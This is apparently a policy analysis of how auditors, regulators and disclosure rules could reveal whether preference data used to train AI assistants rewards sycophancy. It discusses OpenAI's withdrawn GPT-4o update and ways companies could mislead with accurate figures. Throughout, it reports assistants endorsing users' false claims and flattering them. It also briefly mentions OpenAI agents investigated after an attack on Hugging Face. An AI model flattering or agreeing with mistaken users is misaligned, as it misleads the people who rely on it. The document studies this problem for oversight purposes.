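By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing in public about the scope of the audit. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced it to one part of one model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that this was only the initial access, that Meinke had misrepresented it, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither man identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't judge who is right. A public list of the materials an auditor will receive, with delivery dates, would make such disputes much easier to settle.

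Earlier arrangements also did not include preference data. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic shared an unredacted copy and sample data from its alignment tests, according to METR's review. These materials already existed, and METR did not draw the sample itself. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for sycophancy and other faults, but they examined only how the models behaved. Both companies' models were sycophantic to some degree, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

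### What laws, regulators and courts can reach

Embedded evaluation is voluntary, so a company can narrow or end it. Legal powers are harder to escape, but most were designed for other purposes.

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documentation from providers of general-purpose models, along with any further information it needs to assess whether they comply with the Act. This could include annotation guidelines or statistics on preference data, if the Commission can connect them to a legal duty. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do so, but this power centres on the model itself. Neither article lets a university team apply for access on its own initiative.

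Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. The European Commission's detailed rules of 2025 give the results of A/B tests as an example of such data, and side-by-side tests of two responses are similar. But the article covers only services that the Commission has designated as very large, so an AI assistant is covered only if it is such a service or part of one. A provider can also ask for a request to be changed to protect security or trade secrets, but must then propose another way to supply suitable data.

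American audit bills would cover preference data only indirectly. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some legal protection. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. Such audits would include preference data only if the certifying body or the client asked for them. The Decoder groups Illinois's SB 315 with two transparency bills that focus on catastrophic risks, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE. An audit under SB 315 would examine preference data only if a duty being audited depended on them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now proposes mandatory testing that covers cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, so it would also leave out ordinary sycophancy.

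The clearest official demand about sycophancy came in December 2025, when dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. They asked the companies to let independent auditors test models and publish the findings without company approval. The letter was about what models tell users, and it did not compel any company to hand over data. But attorneys general can usually demand documents when they investigate possible breaches of consumer-protection law, and those documents could include rating instructions and internal studies of user ratings.

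The Federal Trade Commission has similar powers. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots and how they make money from engagement. In 2026, it opened an industry-wide probe of AI developers. The agency can compel companies to answer questions about preference data, but it keeps much of what it receives confidential. Researchers would have to wait for a public report or persuade the agency to hire them.

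Courts can order companies to hand over very large samples of data. In the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, despite the company's privacy objections. But those conversations record the assistant's behaviour rather than preference data, and the parties can use them only for the lawsuit. Preference data would be easier to obtain in a case where sycophancy is at issue, such as *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in 2025, in which parents blame ChatGPT's validating responses for their son's death. Even then, the public might see the evidence only if it came up in a ruling or at trial.

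### Companies' objections

Trade secrets are the hardest objection to answer. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. An evaluator may need the same information that a company regards as valuable intellectual property. After the METR report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

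That argument is reasonable for methods that speed up AI research. It is much weaker for an agreement margin, since a rival would gain almost no insight into training from learning that raters preferred the more agreeable response in 28% of comparisons on invalid claims. The weights of the reward signals are more sensitive, but an auditor can often use the total reward instead. If the audit finds a problem, the company can investigate the cause itself and let the auditor repeat the test after the fix.

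Privacy objections apply mainly where people have to read the text, as when they check the grader. If the company asks users for permission, those who agree may differ from those who refuse. The company can measure part of this difference by running the grader on both groups internally and comparing the margins.

A company may also worry that giving more people access makes a leak or theft more likely. Evaluators have developed procedures to reduce this risk, such as METR's (2026) six levels of confidentiality, which range from public to internally siloed and limit who on METR's own staff knows what. For a sycophancy audit, the reward model can stay on the company's servers and the auditors can work on the company's computers. But strict secrecy can discourage employees from pointing out errors. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing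 information inappropriately during an outside collaboration, and the three think the new terms make it easy for the company to hide things. The engineers who handle preference data should therefore have written permission to answer an auditor's questions about it.

The expert judgments are a modest expense. If 3,000 comparisons each need three judgments of three minutes, the work takes 450 hours and costs $45,000 at $100 an hour. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. Finding old datasets and rebuilding the software that processed them will probably cost more than the experts, but only the company can estimate how much. It could reduce that cost in future by saving each dataset, its guidelines and its reward model together when training starts.

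Researchers also need enough time. Three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate OpenAI's agents after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. At eight hours a day, three people have 144 working hours in six days, less than a third of what the expert judgments alone would take.

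## What developers disclose and what the law makes them disclose

Researchers without access to a company have to rely on what it publishes, by choice or because a law requires it. The best-known voluntary disclosure about user ratings and sycophancy concerns the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough complaints and internal data to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

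OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, different use of memory and user feedback, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

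The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's post to a good postmortem of a service outage. The comparison fits the post's unusually candid description of the review process. But outage postmortems normally include the measurements that engineers used to locate the fault, and OpenAI published none.

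The post establishes that OpenAI used thumbs ratings as a reward signal for a widely used model, and that people with access to the data thought user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". This is useful evidence, but OpenAI did not give an agreement margin or separate users who were right from users who were wrong. The company also hedged nearly every causal claim, which was appropriate a week after the launch. It called the explanation an "early assessment", wrote that the changes "may have played a part", and described the effect of user feedback as "likely".

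The favourable A/B tests are weak evidence that users wanted sycophancy. The users liked a model that had changed in several ways, and OpenAI did not publish how much they liked it or which conversations they were judging.

An ablation, in which researchers retrain or rerun a system with one change removed at a time, would have helped most. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, so it had evidently tested them separately, but without a deployment test for sycophancy. Its account doesn't show whether the thumbs signal or the combination of changes caused most of the sycophancy. Suppose the old model endorsed 10% of users' false claims and the new one 25%. If the thumbs signal alone would have raised the rate to 24%, it caused nearly all of the increase. If each change alone would have raised the rate to only 11%, the increase came mostly from combining them.

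The missing weights matter too, because a new signal can make a model more sycophantic even if it has no preference for agreement. Suppose the primary signal gives endorsement of a false belief a disadvantage of 0.2 and at first makes up the whole reward. The company then gives 30% of the weight to thumbs ratings. Using the idealised training formula from earlier, with a starting rate of 30% and τ at 0.1, the results are:

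| Reward | Net advantage of endorsement | Endorsement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | −0.20 | 5% |
| 30% thumbs ratings, indifferent to agreement | −0.14 | 10% |
| 30% thumbs ratings, favouring endorsement by 0.3 | −0.05 | 21% |

Endorsement nearly doubles in the second row simply because the primary signal has less influence. OpenAI described both this effect and a bias in the ratings, but only the bias would be relevant to whether the public finding transfers to its data. Without the weights and the scores, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

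It is also unclear when OpenAI began training on thumbs ratings. Willison was surprised that the April update appeared to be the first to use them in this way. But OpenAI said in its first explanation that it already used such ratings to teach its models. The April signal may have been a second use of the same data. If so, comparing the update with earlier versions of GPT-4o would not isolate the effect of training on the ratings. OpenAI's later ARGO paper, another voluntary disclosure, describes what its users' preferences reward but doesn't settle when the training began.

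### What the documentation laws cover

Several laws now require AI developers to document their models, and some of these cover human feedback in general terms. None requires a company to measure whether its raters favor responses that agree with mistaken users.

| Document | Content closest to preference data | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation (Annex XI) | Training methods, what the model optimises for, and the origin, amount and curation of training data | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
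| EU AI Act, information for downstream providers (Annex XII) | Type, origin and curation of training data | Companies that build the model into their own products |
| EU code of practice, Model Documentation Form | The topics of both annexes in a standard format | The same authorities and companies |
| EU AI Act, public summary of training content | Broad types and sources of data, including user data | The public |
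| California's AB 2013 | A high-level summary of datasets, including types of labels | The public |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing specific, since it concerns catastrophic risk | The public, with some reports going only to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nothing specific, for the same reason | The public, with some reports going only to the state |

Annex XI comes closest to what a sycophancy study needs. In the text reproduced by Springlex, providers must describe their key design choices, the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A company that optimises for users' thumbs ratings would find it hard to meet this requirement without mentioning them. Providers must also describe the type, provenance, number of data points and main characteristics of their training data, and how they curated it. Providers of the most capable models, which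 the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must also describe alignment and fine-tuning where applicable.

A company could still comply without revealing much. It could write that it trained on "human preference data from contractors and users", give the number of comparisons and describe how it removed spam. The annex doesn't explicitly require companies to disclose the rating instructions or the weight of each reward signal. It covers methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable, and a regulator could argue that a preference for agreeing with mistaken users is such a bias. Even then, the company could describe its method without reporting the results.

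The annex also concerns data used to train the general-purpose model. If a company uses raters' comparisons to train a separate reward model, it might argue that this clause doesn't cover the comparisons, even though they shape everything the assistant learns from the reward model. That argument seems weak, because providers must also describe their training methods. It wouldn't work for a company that trains its assistant directly on the comparisons.

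Few people will read these documents. Article 53 of the *EU AI Act* requires a provider to keep its technical documentation up to date and to supply it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, therefore sees the documentation only if it asks, and it must protect any trade secrets it receives. Downstream companies get less detail, because the data clause in the European Commission's text of Annex XII covers type, provenance and curation but omits the number of data points and their main characteristics.

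The Model Documentation Form is in the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act. The form has boxes for the information the annexes require, including one for the stages of training and what they optimise for, and another for how the company obtained and selected its data. A conscientious company would mention human preferences in the training box and its raters in the data box. But the boxes are meant for short descriptions, and there is none for the results of a bias test.

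*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of this documentation. The code can't require them to publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the full code when the index appeared in December 2025. Meta had not, but it still has to comply with the Act.

The public summary is the only one of the EU documents that anyone can read. Its template covers all stages of training, including preference data, and includes a question about whether the provider used data from users' interactions with its products. But the template is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders find out where content came from. Providers report the size of their data in broad bands, which hide preference data almost completely. A million comparisons of 1,000 tokens each would be a billion tokens,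 or 0.01% of a training set of 10 trillion.

OpenAI's published summaries are too general to show how it uses preference data. OpenAI describes the text used for GPT-5.5 as more than 10 trillion tokens of public data, data from partnerships, synthetic data and "human-generated text", which could include specialists' example answers, written explanations of their choices, or neither. It describes the text used for GPT-5.2 in the same words, so readers couldn't tell from these descriptions if the company had doubled the weight of user ratings between the two models.

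California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The law defines training to include fine-tuning. For labelled datasets, the summary must describe the types of labels, so AB 2013 is the most promising public disclosure requirement for preference data. A company that trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should say so. But it can give the number of data points as a range, and "human preference labels" would probably suffice as a description of the labels. The law doesn't require the company to disclose what the raters were told or which responses they preferred.

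SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Both laws set the threshold for catastrophic risk at mass casualties or enormous financial damage. Sycophancy would not ordinarily meet that threshold, even if an assistant told millions of people they were right to quarrel with their families, so neither law gives developers a reason to document their preference data.

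### What the transparency index scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford, has more detailed disclosure criteria than these laws. The 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Five of them relate to preference data: which of a company's products supply usage data for training, how the company notifies users, where it gets new human-generated data, what instructions it gives the people who produce that data, and how it pays and protects them.

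These five belong to a group of 12 indicators on data acquisition. Wan and colleagues gave the following scores for the group:

| Company | Model scored | Data acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 100% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 33% |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 33% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 25% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 8% |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 0% |
| Average of all 13 companies | | 31% |

OpenAI's 8% is one point out of 12. The company prepared its own submission, so the score isn't low because researchers overlooked a document. OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" when asked for its main sources of new human-generated data, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

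The scores describe the companies' main models in mid-2025, before regulators could impose penalties under the EU rules, and companies may have disclosed more since. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but the two years are hard to compare because more than half of the indicators were new and the researchers had made others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Meta had earlier disclosed its instructions for creating data but did not do so for Llama 4, a directly relevant change that is harder to attribute to the new indicators or lower participation.

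IBM's perfect score shows that a company can answer all 12 questions and stay in business. The precedent is limited because IBM sells mainly to other companies, which may insist on knowing what they are buying. The companies with the most user ratings run popular consumer chatbots, and their customers seldom ask about training data.

A company could get a perfect score without disclosing the weights of its reward signals or any measurement of what raters prefer, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether its raters favor sycophantic answers. Wan and colleagues aligned their indicators with the EU's official template for training summaries, so they expect scores to rise as companies publish those summaries. A company could therefore raise its score in the next few years without publishing anything new about how its raters judge answers to mistaken users.

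### A minimum disclosure

A useful disclosure could fit on a page or two, with one entry for each reward signal, whether it comes from specialists, users or an AI judge with a rubric. The entry below describes an imaginary company's reward model, trained on side-by-side product tests. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | 400,000 side-by-side tests in the company's chatbot, January to June 2026 |
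| Raters | Users judging responses to their own prompts |
| Instructions | "Which response do you prefer?", with no further guidance |
| Share of training | Counts on 60% of reinforcement-learning prompts, excluding code and mathematics |
| Relative weight | 25% of the reward on those prompts; typical spread of scores within a prompt, 1.0 |
| Margin, valid claims | +14% (95% interval +12% to +16%) |
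| Margin, unsupported or contested claims | +11% (+8% to +14%) |
| Margin, unverifiable claims | +12% (+10% to +14%) |
| Margin, invalid claims | +9% (+6% to +12%), from 3,600 comparisons, half of them ties |
| Grader | Name and version, with 2,500 human labels used to correct its errors |
| Same grader on HH-RLHF, invalid claims | +8% (+6% to +10%) |

For thumbs ratings and rubric scores, the company would use each signal to score a common set of response pairs and report how often the more agreeable response got the higher score.

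The spread of scores appears beside the weight because a signal's influence depends on both. Suppose one signal has a weight of 80% and its scores for different responses to the same prompt typically differ by 0.5, while another has a weight of 20% and scores that differ by 2. The two signals then matter equally, because each moves the total reward by about 0.4.

In the example, the users' margin on invalid claims is 1 point above the public one, and the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +4 points. The interval lies within the 5-point tolerance, so by the decision table given earlier, the public finding transfers to the users' choices. Their margin is only 5 points lower when they are wrong than when they are right, so these users mostly reward agreement whether or not they are right.

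A reader can also use the entry to estimate how strongly the company's other signals must counter this preference. With half of the comparisons tied, a margin of +9% means that the more agreeable response wins 59% of the untied ones. A reward model that learned this preference would score that response about 0.36 higher, since σ(0.36) is 0.59. At a weight of 25%, this adds 0.09 to the total reward. The other signals share the remaining 75%, so they must penalise agreement with invalid claims by about 0.12 on average to cancel it. This figure is approximate, because a reward model's average score gap can differ from the one that the raters' overall choices imply. A reader could check the entries for the other signals to see whether they penalise agreement this much.

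This one entry doesn't show whether the company's chatbot is sycophantic, which also depends on the other signals and on supervised fine-tuning.

The company should publish a new version of the table whenever it adds a signal or changes a weight. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so an annual table would have missed most of them. For the April 2025 update, the table would have listed thumbs ratings as a new signal and probably shown a lower weight for the primary signal. OpenAI would also have had to measure the new signal's margin before launch, so it would have had a figure to consider alongside the testers' vague unease.

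### How a company could mislead with accurate numbers

A company that fills in the table itself can choose what to combine. Suppose 100,000 comparisons from users have a margin of +9% on invalid claims and 900,000 from specialists have a margin of −1%, with invalid claims equally common in both. The combined margin is zero, so the company could report that its raters are neutral. But if it trains a separate reward model on the users' comparisons and gives that model a quarter of the weight, the assistant still learns from a biased signal. The table therefore needs a separate entry for each signal.

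A company could also leave a signal out of the table. Requiring the weights to add up to 100% makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, since the company could inflate the other weights. An outside auditor could catch most such omissions by comparing the table with the rewards logged during training. Without an auditor, readers have to trust the company that the table is complete.

A company could manipulate the result more subtly by trying several graders, which can differ by several points on the same data, and publishing the lowest result. The HH-RLHF line in the table is a partial safeguard that requires no access to the company. A grader that halves every margin will also halve the one for HH-RLHF, which is public, so anybody who can use the same grader can check that figure. The safeguard fails if the grader underrates sycophancy only in the company's own style of response, so outsiders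 would still have to label a sample of the private comparisons.

A margin can also improve while the assistant stays the same. For example, in 1,000 comparisons on invalid claims, the more agreeable response might win 300, lose 200 and tie 500, for a margin of +10%. If the company deletes 100 of those wins from its training data, the margin falls to zero. But the reward model still learns from thousands of comparisons in which raters rightly preferred agreement with users who were correct. If it can't distinguish those users from users who are wrong, it may keep rewarding agreement with both.

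An auditor who only checked the table would be no help here, because every number in it would be true. Companies should also test the reward model and the assistant on new prompts, publish those results beside the margins, and report the margin before and after filtering. Deleting bad comparisons is reasonable to try and may well reduce sycophancy, but the lower margin doesn't show that sycophancy has fallen.

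The last difficulty is that disclosure could harm the company. Companies told Wan and colleagues that much of the missing information was commercially sensitive. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary. Google added that details about training data could help people poison it. That concern is somewhat reasonable for user ratings, because people who knew how heavily a company weighted thumbs-up clicks could judge whether faking many of them was worth the effort.

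Publishing weights as ranges would reduce both risks. If the company in the example reported only that the signal's weight was between 10% and 30%, readers could still work out that the other signals must penalise agreement by between 0.04 and 0.16. An auditor could see the exact weight and confirm that it fell within the published range. The company could also give the auditor its full rating instructions and publish only the passages, if any, about agreement, correction and fact-checking.

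An audit can't remove the disadvantage of publishing first. A company that reports a margin of +9% on invalid claims risks bad press, while a competitor with a margin of +20% can avoid it by publishing nothing. The figure could also help people who sue over harm they blame on a sycophantic chatbot. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest developers try to avoid very low transparency scores but see little reward for high ones, which would explain why five of them cluster in the middle of the index. If they are right, few companies will publish this table voluntarily.

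A legal duty would apply to competitors equally. The AI Office could start by requesting the table from every large provider as part of the technical documentation, since Annex XI already covers training objectives and the characteristics of training data. Providers might object that the annex doesn't require them to calculate new statistics. Even if they complied, their answers would be confidential, though the AI Office might be able to publish the range of margins across companies without naming any.
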